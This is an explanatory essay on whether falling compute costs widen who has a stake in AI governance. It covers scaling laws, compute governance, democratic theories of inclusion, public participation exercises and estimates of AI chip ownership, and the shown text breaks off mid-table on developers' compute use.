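# Who has a stake in AI governance, and will control of AI stay with a few large buyers of hardware?

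## The argument and the background it needs

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, company policies and institutions that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of the debate about it concerns the expense of hardware, because developers build the most capable AI systems in very large data centres full of specialised chips, which few organisations can afford. Many people infer that governing AI mostly means governing a few companies. The opposing argument is that the expense is temporary, so many more developers will be able to build powerful systems, and everyone therefore has a stake in the rules. To judge that argument, a reader needs to know roughly how developers make an AI model, what they pay for, and what more money buys them.

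### Making a model and running it

Today's leading AI systems use neural networks. A neural network is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus a procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. In a language model, the input is text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a guess at the next token. The parameters start out random, so the first guesses are worthless. During pre-training, the developer feeds the network an enormous amount of text, and after each batch an algorithm measures the error in the guesses and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to write, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). A second stage, post-training, refines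 the result with chosen examples and with rewards for good answers. The same report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

"Compute" means the computing power that AI uses and, by extension, the chips that supply it. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. A "frontier model" is one of the most capable models at a given date, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary now.

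Running the finished model is called inference. The parameters no longer change, and the model simply produces one token after another. A single use is cheap next to training, and the arithmetic behind this is short. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, count about 2N operations to pass one token through a model with N parameters. Training needs a backward pass as well, which works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much as the forward one. That makes 6N operations per training token, so for a training text of D tokens the total compute C is

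C ≈ 6ND

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) introduced Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training it took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, while generating a 1,000-token answer takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Training therefore used as much arithmetic as generating about four billion such answers, ignoring the work of reading the questions. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train and only a few to run.

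Popular products get billions of questions. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, points out that with heavy enough use, the total cost of inference (running models) can exceed the cost of training them. This had already happened across the industry by 2024, when Sastry, Heim and colleagues judged in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that most AI compute went to inference.

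Developers can also trade the cost of training a model against the cost of using it. Each answer costs more when the model has more parameters, so a company that expects many users may train a smaller model on far more text than would be best if training were the only cost. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as deliberate overtraining. So-called reasoning systems instead use extra compute at the time of use, writing out intermediate steps before they answer. With either practice, someone still has to pay the large one-time cost of training before anybody can use the model, and a person who obtains the finished parameters does not have to pay it again.

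### What more compute buys

Developers keep paying for larger training runs because the results are unusually predictable. A scaling law is an empirical formula that relates the size of a training run to the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Kaplan's team trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell smoothly as compute increased, in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.050.

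An exponent that small means steeply diminishing returns. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3.4 percent, multiplying it by ten lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss takes roughly a million times as much compute. But the curve was smooth across eight orders of magnitude of compute, so a buyer could predict roughly what a bigger run would achieve.

Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any extra compute into larger models. The Chinchilla researchers corrected this advice after training more than 400 models, concluding that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, which works out at about 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters of an earlier model, Gopher, and four times the data. It used the same compute to train, beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, and needed less compute to run. Because the improvement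 didn't depend on better chips, it is a clean example of a gain in algorithmic efficiency, meaning the performance that a training method gets from a given amount of compute.

Later versions of the law include a floor below which loss cannot fall, because some of human text is simply unpredictable. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

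and putting numbers into their formula gives the following.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 1.99 | – |
| 10²⁴ | 1.90 | 0.09 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.84 | 0.06 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.80 | 0.04 |

Each row uses ten times as much compute as the one before and removes about 30 percent of the remaining distance to the floor.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, calls the scaling law a local empirical model because different experimental regimes give different slopes. Loss is also only a proxy for what people care about. Sastry and colleagues note that the laws predict performance on the training objective much better than performance on any particular task, which can improve suddenly. A drop of 0.04 in loss might have no commercial value, or it might let a model write a working program where it previously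 failed.

### The picture under dispute

If more compute reliably gives better models, and only a few organisations can buy the most compute, then those few will build the best models. This may make a regulator's job easier. Sastry's group argues that chips are easier to oversee than the other ingredients of AI. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to take back once released. A large computing cluster draws as much power as a town, an inspector can count its chips, and its owner can deny people access to it. Very few firms make the chips.

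The policy that follows is appealing because it is meant to leave nearly everyone alone. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI, 2023), a research organisation, urged the British government to govern the compute behind frontier systems "while leaving all other areas of AI development unencumbered". The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge summarised the case similarly, saying that oversight may be easier to establish when it concerns "only a handful of companies".

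The argument is that powerful AI requires huge purchases of hardware, which few can make, so only those few need governing. A stronger version concludes that only those few need to take part in deciding how AI is governed. It would be unfair to attribute either conclusion, without qualification, to the researchers just named. Sastry and colleagues say that small-scale uses of compute can also be dangerous and need other kinds of rules, and they list the concentration of power among the risks of their own proposals. The stronger version looks more like a description of what could happen by default. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, records the worry that decisions made "in a handful of boardrooms" could set the course of AI for the whole world.

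### The reply as a numbered argument

The reply seems to have no founding text. Its parts are scattered over papers that mostly had other purposes, and assembled they come to this:

1. Today the cost of hardware limits who can build the most powerful systems.
2. The cost of any fixed capability falls over time. (A fixed capability is a level of ability held constant, such as that of the best model of 2026.)
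3. Many actors will therefore be able to build systems that only a few can build now.
4. People whom such systems affect, or who are able to build them, have a stake in the rules.
5. So everyone has a stake, and rules designed for a few buyers will stop working.

The first two premises are factual, and the specialists who favour governing compute generally accept both. The third follows from them only if the cost keeps falling for long enough, the chips are for sale to the people in question, and the better methods become known outside the companies that invent them. The last condition has become less certain. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) observe in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that leading developers have grown reluctant to publish their advances.

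Premise 4 is a different kind of claim, about what people are owed, and much of the argument depends on its "or". If being affected is enough for a stake, then a nurse whose hospital relies on an AI system already has one, whatever chips cost, and the first three premises add nothing to the claim that everyone has a stake. They do support the other half of the conclusion in step 5, that rules written for a few buyers will fail. Someone who rejects the forecast about hardware may therefore still accept that everyone has a stake.

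The reasoning also has two gaps. One is that an actor can reach today's capability later without ever reaching the frontier. Sastry and colleagues write that the compute needed for a particular level of ability falls, while the compute needed for a frontier model rises. Pilz and his co-authors illustrate the consequence with an imaginary large investor, mid-sized company and individual, who all benefit from the same improvements in efficiency. The large investor is the first to train a model with some new "Capability X". The company gets there later and the individual later still, by which time the large investor has moved well beyond X. Premise 3 is true in this example, but the large investor is alone at the frontier throughout.

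Whether the original picture still holds in that case depends on what one is worried about. If a certain level of skill is enough to help somebody make a biological weapon, a better model elsewhere is little comfort unless it helps with defence. In algorithmic trading, by contrast, the profit goes to whoever is ahead, and a capability that everyone has is worth very little.

The other gap is between having a stake and having control. People who live below a dam have a stake in how its operators run it, but that stake doesn't give them control of the gates. Likewise, a university that can train a decent model next year will have some control over its own model but none over what the largest companies release. The AI Now Institute holds that access to compute affects who can build AI, what kind they build and who profits. If so, step 5 could be correct without changing who makes the decisions.

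### How the idea developed

The idea that hardware makes AI governable, and that this may not last, predates the current generation of chatbots. Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, called hardware a tangible point of control because its production is centralised and relatively easy to monitor. He added that this advantage "may not be permanent", since techniques for learning from fewer examples might reduce the need for computing power, and dependence on scarce chips would itself encourage people to look for such techniques. Hwang also expected voluntary norms to become harder to enforce as more actors took up the technology. From this he concluded, contrary to the reply, that governing through hardware would become more important.

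Two years later Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, examined the intuition that efficiency erodes the lead of large firms. They were writing about data rather than chips, and found the intuition "only partially correct", because an improvement that lets newcomers in also makes the incumbents' systems better. Pilz, Heim and Brown extended this analysis to compute in 2023. In what is probably the fullest statement of premises 2 and 3, they argue that oversight of large investors helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time". The same year *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for international control of advanced AI, described restrictions on compute as effective in the short term and suggested lowering the permitted amount as methods improved. Sastry and colleagues gave the idea its most quoted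 wording in 2024, when they wrote that AI development becomes "somewhat less governable" each year.

More recent papers reach different conclusions. Gundlach and colleagues went further than the earlier papers, arguing that diminishing returns will eventually bring models built on small budgets close to the performance of the best. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) extends their framework to compute used at inference, where the result depends on the measure. The leader's advantage on a test score must eventually shrink because the score has a maximum, while other measures have no built-in maximum. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues that the frontier is currently concentrating in a few private companies, but takes the early internet as evidence that closed control need not win.

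People who work on regulation commonly worry that compute will become less useful as a means of controlling AI. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) warns that strategies based on compute could become ineffective if algorithms keep improving at their current pace, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the most widely discussed structural threat to such strategies. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible if a single consumer GPU were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. He thinks nobody may be able to tell in advance when the point of no return will come, so he wants governments to secure the means to restrain AI while the hardware is still concentrated.

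## What it means to have a stake, and whether a stake earns a say

Under the reply's fourth premise, people have a stake in the rules if AI systems affect them or if they can build such systems. These two groups currently differ enormously in size. People may also have a stake because they must obey rules about AI or because they helped make AI. How much the price of chips matters depends on which kind of stake is meant.

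### Four senses of "stake"

The broadest way to have a stake in AI is to be affected by it. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes systems that profile prisoners, flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and scan faces in public places without consent. A worker can be flagged this way without ever having used or built an AI product. The committee adds that people often don't know when a system is affecting their rights, so some of those with the most at stake would never think to ask for a say.

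Fewer people are subject to rules about AI than are affected by it. A law about training large models binds the companies that train them, and a law about face recognition binds the police forces and shops that use it, but not the passers-by whose faces they scan. Legal duties can also fall on people with little influence over the technology. The committee complains that developers are far too free to pass liability on to deployers, the often smaller organisations that use their systems.

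Contribution is harder to define. *Position: The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) argues that society as a whole produces the data on which AI depends, and should own and manage it collectively. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) likewise points out that the value of generative AI draws on centuries of human effort. Taxpayers also contribute when a government pays for the research or the machines. In this sense, most people who have ever published any writing have a stake, but a very unequal one. Someone who has posted online daily for twenty years has contributed far more than a child or a speaker of a language with little written text, yet may well have less to lose.

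It is also unclear that contributing earns a say rather than a payment. A farmer who sells wheat to a baker gets no vote on the recipe, but the farmer agreed to the sale, and nobody asked most of the people whose writing went into training data. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) summarises an argument by the philosopher Laura Valentini that gives contribution more weight. Valentini was living in Britain without citizenship during the Brexit referendum and could not vote. She argues that she was entitled to some influence because she helped to sustain the country's cooperative arrangements, and that being affected by the result was not enough by itself. It is doubtful that a collection of scraped web pages is a cooperative arrangement in her sense, since most of the people who wrote them had no idea that they were taking part in anything.

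Of the different senses of "stake", the ability to build powerful AI is the one the fewest people have today, and it depends most directly on hardware. Builders have an interest in rules that would restrict building, but the ability to build mainly gives them power. If regulators ignore a capable builder, their rules may not work, whether or not the builder deserved a say.

### The all-affected and all-subjected principles

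Having a stake in a decision does not by itself give someone the right to help make it. The usual argument that it should is the all-affected principle, also called the all-affected interests principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray trace the idea to Justinian's Roman law code and its modern form to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who wrote in 1970 that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Dahl thought this was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find. He also quickly saw a problem with it, and repeated a Latin American friend's half-serious suggestion that his own people should vote in United States elections.

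*Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (Goodin, 2007) is the most influential recent defence of the principle that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. A democracy can't choose its first electorate by voting, because that vote would need an electorate too, so some principle has to settle who belongs. The principle must also rule out some electorates, or Rhodesia, with its white minority rule, would count as a democracy. Most countries go by territory and nationality, which Goodin thinks seemed reasonable because people who live close together and share a history usually affect one another's lives. If so, their interlinked interests justify the electorate, and territory is only a rough guide to whose interests are linked.

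Goodin then considers giving votes to the people whom a decision actually affects, and rejects this as incoherent. Suppose a county must choose whether a noisy data centre goes in the east or in the west. An eastern site would disturb the eastern villages and a western site the western ones, so nobody can tell who should vote until the vote is over. Goodin therefore extends the vote to everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. But the county could also have put almost anything else on the agenda, including measures that would affect people on other continents, so the principle ultimately requires "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". Goodin accepts that this is impossible in practice and falls back on international law, under which people could receive compensation when decisions elsewhere damage their interests.

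He returned to the subject in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), arguing that living nearby mattered because it made dealings between people more frequent, more varied, deeper and more certain. People now have such dealings with others far away, so the old reason for sharing an electorate with neighbours now applies to those distant people. He writes about globalisation in general, but a fair example is an AI model that one company trains in one country and people in dozens of others consult every day.

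The rival all-subjected principle gives a say in a decision only to those who must obey it. It appeals because it picks out fewer people and bases their claim on something serious, the state's power to coerce them. Goodin objects that a law can greatly harm people it doesn't bind. A national fishing quota binds domestic fishermen but also affects everyone else who fishes the same waters. Likewise, a licensing rule for AI developers would bind the developers but also affect foreigners who rely on their models. Warren (2024), in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, adds that the all-subjected principle by definition leaves out most of the problems that arise because countries depend on one another.

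The all-subjected principle may not be narrow. States claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for counterfeiting the state's currency or planning terrorism, so on paper those foreigners are subject to the state's laws. *Enfranchising all subjected* (Goodin and Arrhenius, 2024) concludes that treating the principle as part of the all-affected principle might best resolve its difficulties. That seems right, since having to obey a law is one way of being affected by it.

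A strict reading of the all-subjected principle has an odd consequence for AI. If a law bound only the handful of companies with the largest data centres, only those companies would be entitled to a say in it. A defender can answer that the law formally binds every citizen, even if few could ever break it. That would entitle citizens to a say, but not people abroad.

### Too many voters and unequal stakes

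Many critics take Goodin's conclusion as proof that an earlier step in the argument is wrong. Warren replies that only effects on self-development and self-determination should count. By self-development he means the chance to develop one's abilities, and by self-determination the chance to govern one's own life, alone and with others. The more seriously a decision affects these interests, the stronger a person's claim to take part in it. Effects on food, shelter, education and security qualify, but missing a new film because the cinema is full does not. Warren uses the same limit to answer Robert Nozick's example of several people who want to marry someone who loves somebody else. The choice affects all of them, but giving them votes on it would destroy the self-determination the principle is meant to protect.

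Goodin (2011) argues in *Democratically Binding* that an ideal world need not limit who votes, but should still limit what they may vote on.

Warren's version gives sensible results for AI. A bakery's choice of stock-keeping software is its own business. A decision to let software rank every applicant for public housing matters a great deal to the applicants. The release of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon matters to everyone, and an electorate of everyone would not be absurd in that case, though it would be difficult to organise. But the limit has drawbacks. As *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* observes, a principle that includes people because of their interests also excludes people who lack those interests, and gives no obvious reason why those included should have equal rights.

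Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, are happy to give up equal power. They hold that power in any decision should be proportional to what each person has at stake. Equal votes are then correct only where stakes are roughly equal, as they may be in a general election. To support this they offer a small theorem. Let I(x) stand for how well a person fares under option x, and let f be a function that gives extra weight to gains for the badly off. When the choice is between x and y, each person's vote has the weight

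weight = | f(I(x)) − f(I(y)) |

If people vote for their own interests, x wins when the combined weight of those who do better under x exceeds that of those who do better under y. This happens exactly when the sum of f(I(x)) over the whole population is larger than the sum of f(I(y)). Because these sums can be ranked, the results can't form a cycle. This removes a well-known defect of ordinary majority rule, where one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A.

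Suppose a town of 100 people is voting on software to detect benefit fraud. Ninety taxpayers would gain 1 unit each, and ten claimants, whom the software would wrongly accuse, would lose 20 units each. The software wins by 90 to 10 if all votes count equally, but loses by 200 to 90 if each vote is weighted by how much the voter would gain or lose.

Weighting votes by stake is difficult in practice because somebody has to measure the stakes, and people have a reason to exaggerate their own when asked. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, compare such weighting with a scheme in which everyone receives the same total voting power and spreads it over decisions as they like. This scheme avoids the measurement but does less for somebody who has a great deal at stake in every decision. Specialists also disagree about what the stakes of AI are. Someone who fears that AI might kill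 everybody will think the stakes nearly equal, which favours equal votes, while someone who worries mainly about faulty benefit software will think them very unequal and want claimants' votes to count for more.

This leaves open what form a say should take. A defendant has more at stake in a trial than anyone else in the courtroom and is kept off the jury for that reason, but gets a lawyer, a hearing and an appeal. Fung and Gray list many forms of influence besides the vote, including speaking at a public meeting, protesting, belonging to a union, and benefiting from laws that require decision-makers to consider the effects of their actions. Warren adds legal standing and the ability to leave.

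A vote may be the wrong way to protect people's interests. The philosopher Anna Stilz, whose argument Fung and Gray report, points out that a minority can have full voting rights and still lack the numbers to defend its interests. If software wrongly marks a worker for dismissal, the right to an effective remedy, which the Joint Committee wants to protect, is probably worth more to that worker than one vote among tens of millions. So the all-affected principle is much more useful for testing whether people have any means of influence at all than for choosing which means they should have.

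### One owner, or a billion laptops

Little of this depends on hardware. Most of it would hold both in a world where a single firm owns every AI chip and always will, and in one where anyone with an ordinary laptop can train a frontier system.

| Sense of "stake" | One-owner world | Laptop world |
|---|---|---|
| Affected by AI | Everyone | Everyone |
| Bound by rules on building AI | The firm | Anyone with a laptop |
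| Contributed data or public money | Most people | Most people |
| Able to build a frontier system | The firm | Anyone with a laptop |

In the one-owner world, the firm decides what its systems may do, what they cost and who may use them. Those decisions affect everyone whose employer, doctor or government relies on AI. Even if the firm switched off all its chips, it would affect patients its models might have helped cure. These patients count as affected on Goodin's view because it emphasizes possible outcomes.

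In the laptop world, people anywhere can cause effects that reach everyone else. Fung and Gray discuss a similar case from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a Texas billionaire tries to cool the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere from an enormous gun. Some regions get a milder climate and others get worse storms. Under the all-affected principle, everyone in the world should have a say over the gun, even though one man pays for it. A laptop owner about to release a dangerous model would be in the same position as the billionaire, but wouldn't need his money.

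Everyone therefore has a stake in both worlds, and the claim needs no forecast about the cost of compute.

The case for a say is, if anything, stronger in the one-owner world. Unhappy customers can't go elsewhere, so they lose one of the means of influence on Warren's list. Fung and Gray cite the philosopher Thomas Christiano's observation that whoever has more at stake in a bargain typically has less power in it, because their alternatives to a deal are worse. A hospital that ran on the single firm's models would be in this weaker position every time its contract came up for renewal.

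Diffusion, the spread of a capability from the first organisations that have it to many others, changes whom the rules must bind and whose cooperation governments need. If a single firm owns the capability, a legislature has only that firm to bind, and inspectors have a limited number of buildings to visit. But the state needs the firm's cooperation, and the firm may demand a lot in return because the state has no other supplier. If the capability runs on any laptop, the rules must bind everybody, which is more people than any inspectorate could visit. The rules can then work only if most people follow them willingly and the authorities can either catch the rest or withstand the harm they do.

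This gives participation a practical use as well as a moral one. Seger and colleagues say that democratic processes aim at legitimacy, by which they mean that people generally accept a decision as fair and well considered, even if they disagree with it. A government would probably need that acceptance to regulate a billion laptops, though it might not if it had only one firm to regulate.

### Access to AI and authority over it

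People who expect cheaper hardware to "democratise" AI usually mean that more people will have it. Seger and colleagues distinguish four meanings of the word. Democratising use means letting more people use AI products. Democratising development means letting more people build or modify them, as Stability AI did when it let anyone download its image generator. Democratising profits means sharing the money through measures such as taxes or a "Windfall Clause", in which a firm commits to giving away part of its profits if they ever reach about 1 percent of the world's economic output. Democratising governance means spreading influence over decisions about AI's use, development and profits.

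Public authority over AI can conflict with wide access to it, because the public may decide to restrict who uses it. Seger and colleagues give the example of software for discovering drugs. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would benefit from using it directly, and a malicious user could use it to find new toxins. A well-informed public might license only a few users and require that the resulting medicines be available to everyone. They conclude that governance takes precedence, since wide access is good only if it fits the interests and values of the people it affects.

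People can gain access to AI without gaining authority over it. In 2023, Meta began sharing the weights of its LLaMA language model with academics and others case by case, to prevent misuse. A week later the weights leaked and anybody could download them, but the public had no part in the decision to make them available. If hardware becomes cheap, capabilities may spread in much the same way.

Mushkani and colleagues propose a "Right to AI", which they call a power right, meaning a right to shape a system's objectives, data and acceptable risks. More familiar proposals offer individuals an explanation or a way to contest a result. They argue that AI has become infrastructure, comparable to utilities or schools, and so needs collective management. They give four grounds: decisions that affect the public need the public's input; large datasets tend to miss the values of minorities; people need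 to be able to form their own views when AI filters what they read; and the data came from everyone. Because the argument rests on people being affected by AI and having contributed to it, it would apply equally whether AI had one owner or ran on people's laptops.

Mushkani and colleagues also warn that inviting people to take part can be an empty gesture. They adapt Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation," which runs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Arnstein counted informing and consulting people as tokenism if they had no power over the outcome. Consumers who can at most fill in a survey are at the bottom of the AI ladder. Just above them are users whose feedback a company collects but who have no part in its decisions.

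### The case against broad participation

One can accept everything so far and still doubt that more people should take part directly. In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Himmelreich (2022) argues that broad participation answers no real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing governance, uses up resources in ways that lead to injustice, and creates its own moral blind spots. He also thinks it is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that motivate the demand for it. He would rather make the executive and administrative parts of government more democratic.

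The charge of duplication is only partly convincing. The Joint Committee found that many existing laws may apply to AI, but that the coverage is patchy, no single body coordinates regulation, and people harmed by AI may get no redress. But it recommends government action and new legislation, the elected route that Himmelreich prefers. Gaps in the law are a reason for more democratic control, which needn't mean more meetings. His position looks weakest when AI is used across borders. An elected government has legitimacy with its own voters, but people in Nairobi who rely on a Californian model don't elect the company's board or the government that regulates it.

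On expertise, *The urban right to AI* (2026) replies that residents should have power over objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, and can leave technical parameters to experts working within those limits. This division of labour is reasonable, but the roles overlap, because how much risk is acceptable depends partly on how likely the harm is, which is a technical question. Citizens' assemblies deal with this by giving their members access to experts. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*, a critique of existing exercises, blames the organisers when participants understand too little.

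The slowness of democratic decisions is a more awkward problem. The philosopher Annette Zimmermann, in *How to really democratize AI*, concedes that democratic publics move slowly, fall for misinformation and sometimes ignore expertise. She answers that control by corporate boards and a technical elite is worse, and proposes strengthening the journalists and activists who keep the public informed. Some people say it is too late because a few firms already control AI, and she replies that such fatalism is self-fulfilling. Her case against corporate control answers those who want companies to decide, but not Himmelreich, who wants accountable officials to decide. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, instead proposes that a global citizens' assembly, independent of both AI companies and national governments, should help to slow development down. A slow procedure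 is less of a handicap when the pace of development is itself up for decision, but only if the companies wait for the result.

Participation also costs money, and organised groups can capture it. *The urban right to AI* proposes scaling the spending to the risk and comparing it with the cost of repairing a harmful system later. People who turn up to a consultation tend to be those with time and strong opinions, and Seger and colleagues accept that self-selected participants have only a weak claim to speak for anyone else. They favour sortition, choosing participants by lottery so that the group resembles the population. A lottery stops an interest group from packing the panel, but the group can still lobby the members, and whoever writes the question and chooses the experts still has influence.

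Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reject eight sceptical arguments as misconceptions but allow that democratising AI may have real drawbacks. Both sides want democratic institutions to control AI. They disagree about how much of that control ordinary people should exercise directly, which is a narrower dispute than the titles suggest.

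### What participation has changed so far

Legislation is the oldest way for people without hardware to get a say. Voters elect legislators, who can bind companies of any size within their jurisdiction. But legislation is indirect and slow to start. For example, the Joint Committee published its findings in September 2026 and gave the British government two months to reply, and a reply is only an early step toward a law.

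Developers have meanwhile consulted the public themselves. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had compared public preferences with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English, to review how models responded in areas where values differ. One of OpenAI's own models, GPT-5 Thinking, graded how relevant each conversation was to each section of the document, and the company measured agreement where the relevance was highest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) puts agreement at 80 percent and reports that OpenAI changed its guidance on political content as a result.

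OpenAI adopted some of the proposals from the exercise but turned down others in two areas, citing practical difficulties. The company chose the questions and the participants, used its own model to help measure the answers, and kept the final decision, so the exercise counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder. Participants also had to read English, which excluded a large part of the population that the models affect.

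Starting in May 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop methods for public input, according to The Decoder. In its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update*, OpenAI reported that most teams had serious difficulty recruiting people with poor internet access. Some also found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, and that optimists were more supportive of how the models behaved. Online surveys may therefore overstate public approval of the models. Many teams also found that opinions changed often, so a single survey goes out of date.

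American local government is a harsher test, because officials there use AI on people who can't decline. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines official records of public participation in three places. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a screening tool to help staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. Detroit's Project Green Light connects cameras at local businesses to the police. Oakland has a process for community control over police surveillance. Residents took part in all three, but the agencies mostly absorbed their comments without substantial consequence. Officials turned the comments into meeting counts, coded feedback and compliance reports, which documented participation but left the agencies' authority unchanged. In one pattern the study describes, purchasing decisions closed off the important choices in advance. Oakland was a partial exception. The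 study relies on official documents, so it may miss unrecorded influence, but it gives little support to the idea that holding public meetings gives residents a share of power.

Citizens' assemblies could in principle do better, since a lottery picks the members and they work through the evidence together. Seger and colleagues report that Meta ran national and transnational pilots of this kind and then a nearly global one, but here too the company decided what to do with the advice. Governments have begun to use assemblies on related subjects. In autumn 2026 about 65 Brussels residents were due to meet to recommend policy on responsible digital technology to the regional government (Hannaert 2026, *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*). A campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI wants to make such deliberation central to international AI governance,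 so that it would reach people whom no single elected government represents.

Participants had the most direct influence in a project where they built the model themselves. Over a year, more than 1,000 volunteers from around the world developed BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. The start-up Hugging Face coordinated them, and the French government provided funding. The volunteers did not have to persuade a company to adopt their advice. But they were AI developers, hardly a cross-section of the people such models affect, and they could not have built the model without outside funding.

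## Who controls AI hardware now

The reply's first premise, that the cost of hardware limits who can build the most powerful AI systems, is hard to dispute in 2026. A data centre that draws one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $38 billion up front, according to *The finances of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI. The "few large buyers" are harder to identify, because an organisation can control AI chips in at least five ways, and each gives a different list of names.

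| Kind of control | Who mainly has it |
|---|---|
| Owning chips | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle |
| Renting chips | OpenAI and Anthropic, among many others |
| Deciding what runs on them | The tenant, or the parent company if a lab belongs to one |
| Supplying them | Nvidia, Broadcom and the manufacturers they depend on |
| Forbidding their sale or use | Governments, above all that of the United States |

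### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The industry calls these companies hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put their share at about two-thirds, up from about 60 percent at the start of 2024. The revision also raised the early 2024 figure, so part of the difference between the estimates must come from revised data rather than new purchases. The newer estimate stops at 2025 because the data for early 2026 weren't final.

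These percentages are shares of computing capacity measured in H100-equivalents. To convert a chip, analysts divide the peak number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. A chip rated 2.3 times as fast counts as 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI reported in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Most of that capacity came from TPUs, which Google designs itself.

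Nobody publishes a register of who owns which chips, so Epoch AI works from sales. It uses each maker's revenue and average prices to estimate how many chips the maker sold, then divides those chips among customers. Nvidia has said several times that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that half between companies partly by using analysts' estimates, and checks the results against each company's capital spending. For example, analysts had put Meta at roughly 11 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If that figure had held in 2025, a smaller share of Meta's capital spending would have gone to Nvidia than before, during a year of heavy AI investment. That seemed unlikely, so Epoch AI raised its estimate for Meta to about 13 percent.

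Epoch AI's method leaves out smuggled chips, informally assigns jointly owned data centres to one company, and counts chips when their makers record the sale, which can be months before anyone switches them on. Peak speed is also an imperfect measure of usefulness because it ignores memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in one year the world's compute grew 2.6 times by peak operations, but its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times.

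The hyperscalers' lead is so large that these gaps probably don't change the main finding. The upward trend is less certain, because Nvidia's other customers increased their purchases faster than the hyperscalers did in the quarter ending in January 2026. The estimate also assigns every TPU to Google, but Broadcom, which supplies them, planned to start selling them to outside customers such as Anthropic. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, so the estimate now depends considerably on who is counted as their owner.

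Even the largest owners are finding the expense difficult. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put expected hyperscaler spending on AI at nearly $700 billion for 2026. In 2025, Microsoft's total capital spending was about $110 billion, Google's $90 billion and Meta's $72 billion. Epoch AI projected in June that the five companies' combined capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep building at the same rate.

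### Who uses them

Three of the five largest owners, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, are not among the leading developers of AI models. Two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, own very little hardware and rent computing time from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives separate estimates of how much compute five leading developers used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

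| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
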